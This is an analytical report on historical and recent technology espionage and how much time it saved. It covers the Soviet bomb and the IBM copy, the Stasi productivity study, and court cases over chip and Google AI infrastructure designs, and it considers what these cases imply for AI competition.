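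Gordin argues that the uranium shortage and weak heavy industry delayed the Soviet bomb more than the physics did. American forecasters had often understood these obstacles, but they had not allowed for Stalin's willingness to sacrifice the needs of an impoverished population to a single project.

### How much time espionage saved

Khariton said espionage brought the first test forward by two or three years. The Carnegie Corporation article similarly estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage. In 1950, Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, put the gain at one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*.

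All of these judgements are counterfactual. The home-grown design offers a rough check. It was ready two years after the copy, even though work on the copy had delayed it, which suggests that the stolen design saved at most two years. The check is imperfect because its designers had learned from the copy and some had read Fuchs's reports.

The time saved also depended on plutonium, since a stolen design could bring a test forward only if there was enough plutonium for a bomb. The reactors produced it in time for the 1949 test. If the uranium to fuel them had arrived two years later, the stolen design might have saved almost no time.

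American surprise at the first Soviet atomic test is a poor measure of how much espionage helped the Soviet program. In September 1948 the CIA thought the most probable date for a test was mid-1953, nearly four years after it actually took place. None of the forecasts Gordin examined explicitly took espionage into account, but they also underestimated Stalin, so the error doesn't show how much either espionage or Stalin contributed.

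Stolen knowledge can also mislead, because a spy can report only what the leading country believes at the time. In 1948 Fuchs passed on a hydrogen bomb concept that American physicists had discussed at Los Alamos two years earlier and that turned out to be unworkable. Moscow gave it to a group under the physicist Yakov Zeldovich but not to a second group under Igor Tamm. Andrei Sakharov, in Tamm's group, proposed a different design, which the Soviet Union tested in August 1953 with a yield of about 400 kilotons.

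### Copying the IBM System/360

By the mid-1960s, Soviet institutes were building several kinds of computer, most of which could not run one another's programs. IBM had announced the System/360, a family of machines of different sizes that shared one basic design, or architecture, so customers could move to a bigger model and keep their software. Soviet planners wanted a similar family, which they called the ES, or Unified System. The project was also known as Ryad ("row").

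V. K. Levin, who ran the pilot project, explains the decision to copy IBM's hardware in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*. Some designers wanted to borrow IBM's ideas and improve on them, but a commission that met in January 1967 insisted on reproducing the foreign structure exactly, because even small changes could stop foreign programs from running. By Levin's account, nobody in the Soviet Union had seriously tried to write a comparable operating system, and copying the hardware would give the country finished software that had taken years to write.

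Much of this required no espionage, because IBM had to supply manuals to customers all over the world and Soviet bookshops sold translations of some of them. The team listed the documents it lacked and then had to obtain them. It also needed access to real IBM computers despite a US embargo. The project therefore combined legal study with extralegal transfer and perhaps outright theft. Levin maintains that IBM did not object, because the copies strengthened its standard against British and German competitors.

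The government also explored licences from the competitors ICL in Britain and Siemens in Germany until late 1969, but it did not provide the foreign currency in time. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, reports that a senior Soviet official had leaked a decision to follow IBM about five years before the official date of December 1969. Levin describes a longer argument, in which some officials favoured the British or German systems until the end.

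Levin thinks people have overstated the importance of this choice, since the foreign systems were very similar. He may be right about the hardware, but a licence would probably have brought engineers who could answer questions, and the theory of tacit knowledge suggests that their help matters more than a complete set of manuals.

The programme, shared by six Soviet-bloc countries, did put more than 15,000 computers into service, according to the online post *RYAD*. The team recruited many young graduates to adapt IBM's software, and in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)*, Levin calls them the decisive factor. Users gained ready-made programming languages and databases that Soviet industry had been unable to supply.

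The planners had also hoped to save time, but they had little success. *Soviet RYAD Computer Program*, a CIA assessment from the 1970s, described the program as at least three years behind schedule. By the time ES machines were in production in the early 1970s, IBM had already announced the successor to the System/360. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978) judged the ES family backward by Western and Japanese standards, though still of considerable economic importance.

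Compatibility with IBM made this lag hard to escape. Soviet engineers could not copy a feature until IBM had released it, and they then had to reproduce it with inferior components. If they departed from IBM's design, they risked being unable to run the software that had justified the copying.

The decision also closed off domestic alternatives. Designers in Minsk had wanted to build their own next generation of small and medium computers, and designers of other Soviet machines believed theirs could be developed much further. Some independent work continued at the Moscow institute that had built the BESM-6, the best-known Soviet computer of the 1960s. The institute was sceptical of the System/360 and later designed the Elbrus series of high-performance machines.

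It is uncertain whether those alternatives would have done better. In the mid-1980s the CIA listed other problems with Soviet computing: the country had been late to adopt computer-aided design, ministries quarrelled with each other, and officials feared that widespread computers would weaken their control of information. A domestic architecture would have faced these problems too, and started with much less software.

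### Line X and the Farewell papers

By 1970 the Soviet leadership had decided to collect Western technology more systematically. It set up Directorate T within the KGB, with an operating arm called Line X. In *Duping the Soviets*, Weiss describes the American response, which he helped to shape as a White House official.

Collection began when state committees, including the Military-Industrial Commission that oversaw the arms ministries, gave the KGB lists of what Soviet industry needed. The KGB's Line X shared the collecting with military intelligence and the East European services. According to a public US intelligence report of 1985, ministries afterwards estimated how much money and time each acquisition had saved. Soviet officials credited documents on the radar of the US F-18 fighter with saving about five years and 35 million roubles. These figures may be too high, because officials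 had good reason to call the documents they had requested useful.

Many of the methods were barely covert. In the 1970s Washington and Moscow set up joint technical commissions, and Line X placed its own people in the visiting delegations. About a third of one 100-member agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers. One visitor to Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. Leading figures from the Soviet computer industry obtained visas to visit a small watch company on Long Island, then asked three days before arrival to add nearly every US computer and semiconductor firm to the itinerary. The request was legal, and its timing left the Defense Department no chance to object.

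Line X also tried covert procurement. It once ordered an embargoed computer through a dummy corporation that existed only for that transaction. US officials intercepted the container and filled it with sandbags.

The West learned how large the effort was from Colonel Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB engineer who evaluated what Line X brought in. French intelligence codenamed him "Farewell". *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024) reports that a Frenchman linked to the counterespionage service had earlier helped Vetrov, then in Paris, hide an incident from his Soviet superiors. Vetrov began supplying documents in 1981, eventually 4,000 in all, and President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him that July. The documents named more than 200 Line X officers and listed what they had obtained and what they still wanted.

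Line X met between two-thirds and three-quarters of its requests. Yet in 1994 Roald Sagdeev, who had been Mikhail Gorbachev's science adviser, wrote that the Soviet Union was still 15 years behind the West in computers and microelectronics. Weiss puts the lag at more than a decade around 1970. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but they are not evidence that the gap had closed. An intelligence service can fill most of its requests without factories being able to use what it delivers, and some of the most important items may never be requested or may be too hard to get. Line X did not obtain designs for a supercomputer, and Soviet engineers could not build one on their own.

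US export policy had helped create the demand. In 1974 President Nixon barred sales of the most powerful computers to communist countries. Weiss observes that Soviet engineers then had to produce their own designs and relied on espionage for what they could not develop. Controls can therefore increase covert collection even when they block open sales.

### The deception operation and the pipeline story

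In January 1982 Weiss suggested to William Casey, the director of the CIA, that the United States should supply Line X with what it wanted, but altered to pass inspection and fail later. Weiss saw little risk in the plan, because if the KGB discovered it, Soviet officials would distrust everything they had collected. According to his account, faulty chips got into Soviet military equipment, defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory, and flawed turbines were installed on a gas pipeline. The allies also expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet officers and their sources, which wrecked Line X in Europe. The Soviet authorities executed Vetrov in 1983, after he stabbed a fellow KGB officer to death and the investigation uncovered his spying.

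The pipeline explosion is the best-known part of the story and the least certain. Intel Today's *The Farewell Dossier* (2025) quotes the columnist William Safire, who wrote in the New York Times that CIA sabotage had caused a huge explosion in Siberia, and notes that everyone involved suspected everyone else of lying. *the secret history of cold war* (2020), which introduces an investigation by the journalist Alex French, says that the pipeline operation "gets murky on close examination". Weiss, who had proposed the operation and was proud of it, mentions the turbines but no explosion, which is a reason to doubt that it happened.

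His broader claim that the Soviets never detected the deception is also hard to verify. A Soviet engineer who threw out a bad chip would probably have blamed poor manufacturing, and the CIA would not have heard about it. The expulsions are much better established than the sabotage.

### Toshiba, Kongsberg and CoCom

John Walker's spy ring had told the Soviet Union about quiet propellers, but the country lacked the machines to make them. In 1981 Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation with links to the KGB, bought four computer-controlled milling machines from a Toshiba subsidiary for $17.4 million. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case* describes machines two storeys high that could shape propellers 30 feet across. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the electronic controllers.

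The sale was illegal, and a false description got it past the Japanese trade ministry. The papers listed a less capable model that exporters were free to sell, and described the user as a civilian electric power facility. Smugglers of AI chips now make similar false declarations. No inspector noticed the deception, but a former employee of a trading company involved in the deal reported it several years later.

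When the affair became public in 1987, the Pentagon said that undoing the damage would cost at least $1 billion. Bown (2023) recalls that nine members of Congress smashed Toshiba stereos with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn. It is hard to say how much the machines helped, because Soviet submarines had started to become quieter before the machines arrived. Still, the purchase gave the Soviet Union equipment that it could not have obtained through espionage.

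The rules that Toshiba and Kongsberg had broken came from CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Its members, Japan, the United States and 14 other NATO countries, agreed on lists of goods to withhold from communist countries. CoCom was not based on a treaty and could not punish anyone. Each member issued its own licences and prosecuted its own companies, and some had little enthusiasm for either. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reports that Norwegian investigators also suspected firms in France, West Germany and Italy of selling milling equipment in breach of the rules.

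Many in Congress wanted to punish the companies. The administration replied, in a statement held at the Reagan Library (1987), that the real weakness lay in national control systems and that allied governments had to fix them. CoCom's members agreed that July to cooperate more closely on licensing and enforcement. In 1988, Congress still imposed a three-year ban on imports from Toshiba's machinery subsidiary and Kongsberg's trading company. Nearly three years after the scandal, the National Academies found that Japan appeared committed to far more rigorous controls than ever before. By then the Soviet bloc was breaking up, and members were questioning CoCom's purpose.

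### Western cases: Slater and Operation Paperclip

The United States began its industrial history by copying British technology. In the late 18th century Britain prohibited the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled textile workers, and Americans tried to get round both bans. In 1787 Tench Coxe, later a senior Treasury official, backed an attempt to smuggle out models of British spinning machines, but the British authorities seized them.

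Samuel Slater succeeded two years later without carrying anything out of England. He had served an apprenticeship in an English cotton mill that used Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning machines, and he left for America at 21 without declaring his trade. In Rhode Island, the merchant Moses Brown had already bought copies of Arkwright's machines, but nobody could make them work properly. Slater rebuilt them with local craftsmen, and by the end of 1790 they were spinning cotton. Brown had the hardware and money but needed someone who had worked with the machines.

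Two decades later the Boston merchant Francis Cabot Lowell toured British mills and studied the power loom. Back in Massachusetts, he and a skilled mechanic, Paul Moody, built a version of it. Their mill at Waltham put spinning and weaving under one roof, which was unusual even in Britain. The United States already had capable mechanics and a large market, and in this case copying led to improvement. Britain lifted its ban on emigration in 1824 and its ban on exporting machinery in 1843.

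After the Second World War the United States recruited on a much larger scale. Operation Paperclip brought in about 1,600 German and Austrian scientists, engineers and technicians, partly for their skills and partly to keep them from the Soviet Union. President Truman's policy excluded active Nazis, but officials altered or withheld damaging records to get some of them admitted. The most famous recruit was Wernher von Braun, whose wartime V-2 rocket slave labourers had built. His team developed the Redstone missile for the US Army. A modified Redstone launched the first American satellite in 1958, and the team later led the design of the Saturn V moon rocket.

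The Soviet Union also took German specialists, including about 200 for its atomic project. One of them, Nikolaus Riehl, helped set up uranium metal production and received the country's highest honour. In October 1946 Soviet troops rounded up more than 2,000 specialists from various fields and put them on trains east. The Soviet Union kept its German rocket engineers apart from the main Soviet design teams and sent them home in the 1950s. Von Braun's group stayed in America and trained others, so the United States got much more than an initial transfer of designs.

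Paperclip is an awkward comparison for present-day recruitment. Germany had been defeated, its scientists had few other prospects, and the United States was trying to outmanoeuvre a third country, the Soviet Union. An AI researcher with several good job offers is in a very different position. The case is better evidence of what intact teams can contribute once they settle than of how easily a government could recruit them.

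### Who kept the records

Much of the testimony about Soviet espionage comes from people with a reputation to defend. After 1991, former KGB officers boasted that spies had given the country its bomb. Khariton and Smirnov replied in *The Khariton version* that these veterans may have exaggerated their role. Scientists had an interest in playing down the spies' role, though many had sincerely believed that their own work was original, because the state had hidden the stolen papers from them and dismissed talk of Fuchs as imperialist propaganda.

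Documents written at the time are more reliable. Kurchatov's reports on the British and American material record what was new to him, and government decrees record missed deadlines. Many of these documents became available only after Holloway had finished his book, and he thinks they would change some details but not the main story.

Even good documents cover an unrepresentative set of cases. Historians sought out the atomic files because the bomb had changed the world, and Weiss wrote about Farewell because he regarded it as a triumph. Line X collected thousands of documents and samples, and very few have a traceable history. Some must have sat unread, as the MAUD report did at first, or led engineers into a dead end. An estimate of two years saved on the bomb is therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary stolen document was worth. Measuring that requires records of an entire espionage programme,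 and the surviving files on the Stasi's scientific spying are unusually close to a full record.

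## A statistical study: what East German espionage did for productivity

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police and intelligence service, logged nearly all the scientific and technical material that its informants in the West sent home. The database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, the economists Glitz and Meyersson (2020) matched it with industrial statistics and estimated that, without this espionage, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. But the historian Kristie Macrakis, who worked for years in the same archive, thinks the programme failed.

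### The Stasi's science and technology sector

The Stasi's foreign intelligence arm had a Sector for Science and Technology, with about 260 full-time staff by the end of 1988. Three departments collected material on different fields, and a fourth evaluated it and passed it to factories and research institutes. According to Macrakis's *Seduced by Secrets* (2008), almost half of all the Stasi's agents in the West were stealing scientific and technical secrets.

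Most informants were engineers or scientists in ordinary jobs at Western companies. Half of the 2,968 informants delivered four items or fewer. The most productive, codenamed Froebel, worked at the East German embassy in Washington and delivered 5,344.

East German companies could request specific material from the Stasi. In November 1986, Wolfgang Biermann of the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena applied for documents and samples of the one-megabit memory chip. Two informants delivered manufacturing information and a chip in 1988, and according to the files, this material partly met the request. The Stasi eventually opened a branch office inside the company.

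East Germany did most of the industrial spying between the two countries. In the 2017 working paper that preceded their published article, Glitz and Meyersson report finding no West German industrial espionage on any meaningful scale. West German companies faced no embargo, and Western intelligence services were more interested in political and military secrets.

### Matching stolen documents to industries

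The database lists 189,725 items received between 1968 and 1989. Stasi evaluators tagged each one with five or six keywords on average, such as "microelectronics" or "metallurgy". Glitz and Meyersson took the 2,000 most common keywords and assigned as many as they could to 16 industries. This let them match 151,627 items to at least one industry, and about two-thirds of those concerned computers and electronics.

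They compared these flows with total factor productivity, which is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. If two factories have the same machines and the same number of workers but one produces more, it has higher total factor productivity. In symbols, output is

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

where K is capital, L is labour, α is capital's share of income and A is total factor productivity. Better technology raises A, but so does better management or a more reliable supply of parts.

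East German statistics are notoriously unreliable, so the study used figures that the researcher Gerhard Heske had rebuilt from confidential internal records. Heske converted them into Western currency using the prices of goods that were priced in both currencies around the monetary union of July 1990. Errors in the conversion matter less because the study examines changes in the productivity gap rather than its size.

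### The regression

For each industry and year, Glitz and Meyersson estimated

Δ ln(A_W / A_E) = ρ(S / Y_E) + ηP − θ ln(A_W / A_E) + λ + π + ε

The left side is the change in an industry's West-to-East productivity gap over the next three years. S is the number of items the Stasi received about that industry in the previous three years, and Y_E is the industry's East German output in millions of euros. P is the difference between the two countries' patent applications per million euros of output, a proxy for their own research. The next term is the productivity gap at the start of the period, included because an industry that is further behind may catch up faster. λ is a constant for each industry, π is a constant for each year, and ε is the variation these terms don't explain.

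Because of λ and π, the regression compares an industry in years when it received unusually many items with the same industry in years when it received fewer, after removing whatever affected all industries at once. If espionage helped, ρ should be negative.

Glitz and Meyersson estimate ρ at −0.049 in the working paper and at −0.052 in the published article's online appendix, where capital shares vary by country and industry. A one-standard-deviation increase of 1.4 items per million euros of output therefore narrowed the productivity gap by about 7 per cent over three years. Almost all of this came from faster growth in the East, with no measurable effect on West German productivity.

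### Two instruments and a placebo test

The Stasi did not choose its targets at random. The regression would overestimate the effect of espionage if the Stasi concentrated on industries that were about to catch up anyway, and underestimate it if the Stasi concentrated on industries that were falling behind or found more to steal wherever the West was innovating fastest.

Economists deal with this problem by using an instrument, something that changes the amount of espionage but has no other link to productivity. Glitz and Meyersson used two instruments. The first is based on informants who were already active in 1970. Most had technical training and a career in one company, so the Stasi could not easily move them to another industry. Their jobs in 1970 therefore predict which industries would receive more material later, regardless of what the Stasi wanted in the 1980s.

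The second uses productive informants who stopped reporting, for example because they retired, lost their jobs or were nearly exposed. The industries they covered then lost a steady supply of items for reasons that probably had little to do with East German planning.

Both instruments give larger effects than the plain regression (−0.072 and −0.120, in the appendix). This suggests that the plain regression, if anything, understates the effect, though the working paper's versions of these estimates were not statistically distinguishable from the plain one.

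Glitz and Meyersson ran a placebo test to check whether material stolen for East Germany also seemed to help countries that never received it. They repeated the regression for 18 other developed economies, using output per worker. The combined estimate was −0.015 and statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with −0.038 for East Germany. The test is weaker for single countries. The estimate for the United States was −0.059, larger in magnitude than East Germany's, but its margin of error was too wide to support much of a conclusion.

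The appendix also contains some less favourable results. With only 16 industries, standard tests can make an estimate look more certain than it is, so the study used a stricter one. On that test, if espionage had no effect, an estimate as large as the plain one would turn up about 1 per cent of the time. With the two instruments, the figure is about 15 per cent. Measuring changes over one year or five years instead of three gives smaller and less certain effects. The effect remains when the number of items is divided by output in various ways, but not when the number of items is divided by the number of workers. The evidence that espionage helped is reasonably good, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

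### Why the headline figures differ

Glitz and Meyersson simulated East German productivity without espionage to find the total effect. Their June 2017 working paper and published article report the result in ways that are easy to confuse.

According to the working paper, West German productivity was 189 per cent higher than East German productivity in 1989, and this gap "would have been 6.3 percentage points larger" without espionage. The 189 per cent is an ordinary percentage, meaning that the West produced 2.89 times as much from the same inputs. The 6.3 comes from a logarithmic scale, so without espionage the ratio would have been 6.3 per cent higher, or 3.07, and the gap would have been 207 per cent. The electronics figures, 562 per cent instead of 416, are already ordinary percentages, so comparing them with the 6.3 makes the difference between electronics and the average look greater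 than it was.

A second working paper followed in August 2017. *The benefits of industrial espionage*, a summary from the Barcelona School of Economics, reports its result as a 9.5 per cent larger gap. That is almost exactly the increase from 189 to 207, so it is probably the same estimate in another unit.

| Version | Result as stated | Change in the East-to-West ratio without espionage |
|---|---|---|
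| June 2017, all industries | 189% gap, 6.3 "points" larger | 5.9% lower |
| June 2017, electronics | 562% gap instead of 416% | 22% lower |
| August 2017, all industries | Gap 9.5% bigger | About 6% lower |
| 2020, all industries | Ratio 13.3% lower | 13.3% lower |

Even after this conversion, the published effect is more than twice the earlier one. Since ρ barely changed, the increase probably comes from a change in how the simulation was run. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) expresses the published result as a gain from espionage, which kept East German productivity about 15 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been, a return of roughly 10 billion euros a year.

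Espionage looks very cheap by comparison. The last head of the foreign intelligence arm told a parliamentary committee that the arm's operational budget in the late 1980s was about 17.5 million East German marks plus 13.5 million West German marks a year. These figures are hard to check and leave out what factories spent on making stolen designs work.

### What kind of espionage paid

From 1980 Stasi evaluators graded many items for quality, and rated only 2.8 per cent of these "very valuable". In the working paper, one such item had about 70 times the effect of an average item. Items rated "average" or "valuable", which made up most of the graded material, had no detectable effect. Although items of "low value" also seem to have helped, most of what the Stasi collected was probably dispensable.

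Espionage also worked better in cases where East Germany's productivity was already close to the West's. Glitz and Meyersson divided their observations into four groups by the size of the productivity gap. The effect of an extra item was −0.388 in the group with the smallest gaps, and −0.128, −0.065 and −0.032 in the groups with progressively larger gaps, though the last estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. They attribute this pattern to absorptive capacity, meaning that engineers who nearly matched their Western colleagues could put the material to use.

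This finding casts doubt on the electronics estimate. The working paper's simulation applies the same average effect per item to every industry, but the gap in electronics was much wider than average. Each item therefore probably had a smaller effect there, and the gap without espionage might have stayed well below 562 per cent. The finding also suggests that the Stasi's priorities were poor, since two-thirds of the matched material concerned an industry that was badly placed to use it.

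The third finding is that industries receiving more stolen material later applied for fewer patents. In the working paper, an extra 1.4 items per million euros of output went with a drop in patent applications equal to about half the East German average. A manager who could order a Western design from the Stasi had less reason to pay for a laboratory. In the simulation, this decline in domestic research cancelled about a quarter of the gain from espionage.

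The harm may have been greater than estimated. Patents are a rough measure of research, particularly in a planned economy, and the regression follows productivity for only three years. A laboratory that loses its best people may take much longer to recover.

### Macrakis's case that the programme failed

Macrakis argues that the Stasi overestimated the power of secrets to solve problems and built an insular spy culture whose members cared more about its power than about national security. She thinks the secrecy that espionage requires damaged research, which depends on people exchanging ideas.

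She accepts that East Germany had early successes, such as copying IBM's System/360 computer. It ran into trouble in the late 1970s and 1980s, when it tried to make advanced memory chips. That required vastly more spying and embargoed equipment, and years of easy access to secrets had discouraged investment in research. "Maybe they caught up a little bit," she told Science magazine, in an interview reposted by OODA Loop, but computing ended in "a fiasco".

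The statistics support her view on electronics. West Germany's lead in that industry grew from 376 per cent in 1972 to 416 per cent in 1989, despite about 100,000 stolen items. The appendix also reports no reliable effect on East German exports, so there is little sign that espionage produced goods that foreigners wanted to buy.

But Macrakis is mostly asking whether East Germany achieved its goals, and it clearly did not. It probably would have done worse without espionage, though, which is the question Glitz and Meyersson address. Meyersson told the same magazine that espionage was a way to keep up and not a strategy for becoming a world leader, which Macrakis could accept. They still disagree about the long-term damage to research, which the regression can't settle.

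The failure also had a lot to do with East Germany itself. In a 2009 essay, Macrakis noted that parts of Japan's electronics industry had turned secrets into products far more skilfully, helped by a much stronger economy.

### What carries over to AI

The 13.3 per cent figure is almost useless as a guide to AI. East German productivity grew by about 4.6 per cent every three years, so a 15 per cent gain equalled roughly nine years of progress. In a technology whose productivity doubled every year, the same gain would equal about two and a half months of progress.

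East Germany also had few other ways to learn from the West. It had a planned economy and faced the CoCom embargo, while a Chinese AI company can read published research, download open models and hire people trained abroad. A stolen document is less useful if its contents are available elsewhere. Glitz and Meyersson tested whether espionage mattered more in industries with higher barriers to imports and found no clear difference, but even East Germany's more open industries were fairly closed by modern standards.

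They suggest that stolen information may still raise productivity in much the same way in countries with strong central governments, such as China. But a strong central government does not guarantee this. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) notes that the technology the Soviet Union acquired often led to dead ends instead of sustained progress.

The finding about quality probably does apply to AI. If a few items account for most of the benefit, counting hacking incidents or arrests is a poor way to estimate how much a rival has gained. A single copy of a leading model's weights could matter more than thousands of internal documents. The finding about distance from the frontier also applies, because Chinese developers are only months behind and already know how to train large models. They should be able to use more of what they obtain than East German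 chip makers could.

Crowding-out is harder to predict. An East German state company had little to fear from domestic competitors if it neglected research, whereas Chinese AI companies compete fiercely with one another. A company that only copied would risk losing customers to a Chinese rival that also did its own research. But a company with few chips might reasonably use them to run or imitate a stronger model instead of testing its own ideas.

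## Court records: stolen aircraft, chip and AI designs

The Stasi's database covers a whole espionage programme but seldom shows what happened to a particular stolen design. Criminal trials document a few thefts in detail, using evidence that defence lawyers could challenge. The best-known recent cases differ widely in who directed the theft and what the recipient gained.

### A Chinese intelligence officer and GE's engine fans

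Xu Yanjun was a deputy division director in the Jiangsu branch of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. ITIF notes that this branch has targeted US aerospace technology over the past decade. Xu looked for engineers at Western companies and had Chinese universities invite them to give talks. In 2017 a university in Nanjing invited an engineer from GE Aviation in Ohio, which makes jet engine fans out of carbon composites. The engineer gave the talk that June, met Xu, who used a false name, and received $3,500 plus expenses.

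The FBI found out, and the engineer agreed to help. He sent Xu material that GE and the FBI had approved, including a list of the files on his work laptop. Xu then arranged to meet him in Europe, where he hoped to copy the files. Belgian police arrested Xu in April 2018, and he became the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States for trial. In 2021 a jury convicted him of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and steal trade secrets, and a judge later sentenced him to 20 years. China's foreign ministry called the accusations a fabrication. Xu went home in November 2024, after President Biden granted him clemency as part of a prisoner exchange.

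The evidence of state direction is unusually clear because the defendant was a state officer and investigators could read backups of his phone. But GE controlled what he received, so the trial can't show how much a stolen fan design would have helped Chinese engine makers.

### Micron, UMC and Fujian Jinhua

Fujian Jinhua was a state-backed company founded in 2016 to make DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. It paid UMC, a Taiwanese chip maker, to develop the manufacturing process. UMC hired engineers from the Taiwanese subsidiary of Micron, the largest US memory maker, including the subsidiary's former head. According to the US indictment, one of these recruits brought more than 900 Micron files with him.

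In October 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying Jinhua without a licence. The Justice Department announced criminal charges against Jinhua and UMC a few days later. Jinhua could not equip its factory without American machines, and UMC suspended its work on the project. The plan to mass-produce DRAM stalled, so nobody found out whether Jinhua could have used Micron's process.

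In 2020 UMC pleaded guilty to receiving a stolen trade secret and paid a $60 million fine. Prosecutors dropped the more serious charges against it. Jinhua went to trial without a jury, and in February 2024 a federal judge acquitted it, finding that prosecutors had not proved their case. The Commerce Department had needed much less proof to cut off Jinhua's supplies, and by the acquittal the company had been without them for more than five years.

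### Samsung's process and CXMT

A second Chinese memory company, CXMT, also began in 2016 with local government money, and it did reach mass production. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing it information about Samsung's DRAM process. That December, South Korean prosecutors charged ten more people over a newer generation of the technology. They said that one engineer had copied hundreds of process steps by hand before leaving Samsung, which would not have shown up in any computer log. CXMT then hired more Korean specialists, adjusted the process to suit its equipment, and in 2023 became the first Chinese company to mass-produce that generation.

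If the prosecutors are right, this is the clearest recent case of a recipient using what it obtained. It also fits the theory of tacit knowledge, since CXMT needed both the written steps and people who could adapt them. The case does not show how much time CXMT saved, because the company had also lawfully acquired a large technical archive from Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker, and did years of its own development work.

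South Korean prosecutors also have an easier task than American ones, because they can charge someone with sending designated "core" technology abroad without proving that the person meant to help a foreign state.

### A Japanese supplier and TSMC's newest process

In 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors brought a case over the 2-nanometre process of TSMC, the world's leading contract chip maker. The main defendant had left TSMC for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that sells manufacturing equipment to TSMC. Prosecutors said that he persuaded former colleagues to share confidential documents and that he photographed them. They believed he wanted to improve Tokyo Electron's etching machines so that TSMC would buy more of them.

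The prosecutors used Taiwan's national security law and asked for prison sentences of 7 to 14 years for three engineers. In December 2025 they also charged the subsidiary, saying it had failed to prevent the theft. Tokyo Electron dismissed its employee and said it had found no sign the information had reached third parties.

According to prosecutors, the motive was to sell more to the victim. Anyone who measured Chinese espionage by counting prosecutions under national security laws would misclassify this case.

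### What Linwei Ding took from Google

The most important AI case concerns Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. He worked on software that helps graphics processing units (GPUs) run efficiently in Google's data centres. Most companies use these chips to train AI models.

According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), between May 2022 and May 2023 Ding copied text from internal documents into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. This helped him avoid immediate detection. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the total as 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. Other counts are smaller, probably because they cover only the material that prosecutors presented as trade secrets. The Department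 of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* mentions more than 2,000 pages, and the lawyers' closing arguments dealt with 105 documents.

The indictment lists seven categories of secrets. Several concern the tensor processing unit (TPU), an AI chip that Google designs for itself, and the machines that connect thousands of TPUs. Others concern Google's GPU systems, the software that makes these chips work as one supercomputer, and a network card that moves data quickly between them. No category covers model weights. The files described how to build and run a data centre for training AI, so they would have been most useful to a company that was short of good infrastructure.

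The two sides disagreed at trial about the value of the files. Prosecutors said their experts had shown that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a system that took Google more than ten years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The defence replied that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the documents, that some carried no confidentiality notice, and that some of the information was already in published patents.

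The jury agreed with the prosecutors that these were trade secrets, but the verdict doesn't establish how many years a rival would have saved. A rival would still have needed an advanced factory to make chips from the TPU designs. The software for managing a cluster (a large group of connected chips) would have been easier to transfer, particularly with the help of an engineer who had worked on such software, but it would still have needed adapting to other hardware.

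### The two start-ups

In June 2022, about three weeks after the first upload, Ding received emails from the chief executive of Rongshu, a young technology company in Beijing. The emails showed that Rongshu had offered to make him chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent that winter in China and joined meetings with Rongshu's investors, and he never told Google about his dealings with the company.

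By May 2023 Ding had founded his own company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, which planned to sell software for managing AI clusters. MiraclePlus, a start-up incubator, agreed to invest in return for a 7 per cent stake. Ding circulated a Zhisuan document that referred to Google's platform of ten thousand chips and stated "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". The document is good evidence of what he intended but poor evidence of what Zhisuan could do, since founders routinely exaggerate to raise money and the indictment describes a product the company had only proposed to develop.

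Google discovered the thefts late. In December 2023 it noticed that Ding had uploaded more files while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement saying that he had deleted everything. Six days later he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing, and he resigned on 26 December. Google then learned that he had pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing the month before. It searched his network history only after learning this, and found the uploads of 2022 and 2023. A colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the office entrance to make him appear to be at work.

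Google had logged Ding's activity all along but did not notice his first uploads for more than 18 months. A more careful thief who avoided public investor events might never have been charged.

### What prosecutors had to prove about the Chinese state

Prosecutors charged Ding twice for each of the seven categories, once with theft of trade secrets and once with economic espionage. To prove economic espionage, they had to show that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, its agent or a "foreign instrumentality", meaning an organisation that a foreign government substantially owns, controls or sponsors.

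Ding argued in 2025 that the espionage charges should fail because no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this argument, ruling that the law does not require any contact with a government, Courthouse News reported. A thief who acts alone can commit economic espionage if he intends the theft to help a foreign state.

Most of the evidence of such an intention dated from the autumn of 2023. Ding circulated a presentation that quoted Chinese government policies on AI. He applied to a talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China reach an international level in computing infrastructure. A Zhisuan memo described plans to sell to government agencies and universities. Prosecutors also said he meant to help two state-controlled entities with a supercomputer and custom AI chips.

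The jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026 after an 11-day trial and three hours of deliberation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The Justice Department called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

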